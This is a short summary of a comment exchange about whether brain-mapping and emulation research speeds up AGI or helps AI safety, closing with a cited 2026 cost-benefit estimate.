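A commenter agrees with the post about projects that aim at complete emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that smaller studies have already collected most of the data a complete map would provide about it. A map could also help researchers understand the few thousand groups of neurons behind innate drives, including compassion, which might help them make AI safer. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, characterizing them all would take centuries. The post's author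 replies that many people have accepted a little AI progress expecting a lot of safety in return, only to find it was a bad trade, and that funders can't reliably tell which trades are good.

The 2026 assessment estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This estimate is an average for modest, early-stage spending, so it doesn't refute the post, which is mainly about projects that get close to a working human copy. A huge project that stopped just short of success could do a great deal of harm even if a small mapping program did almost none.
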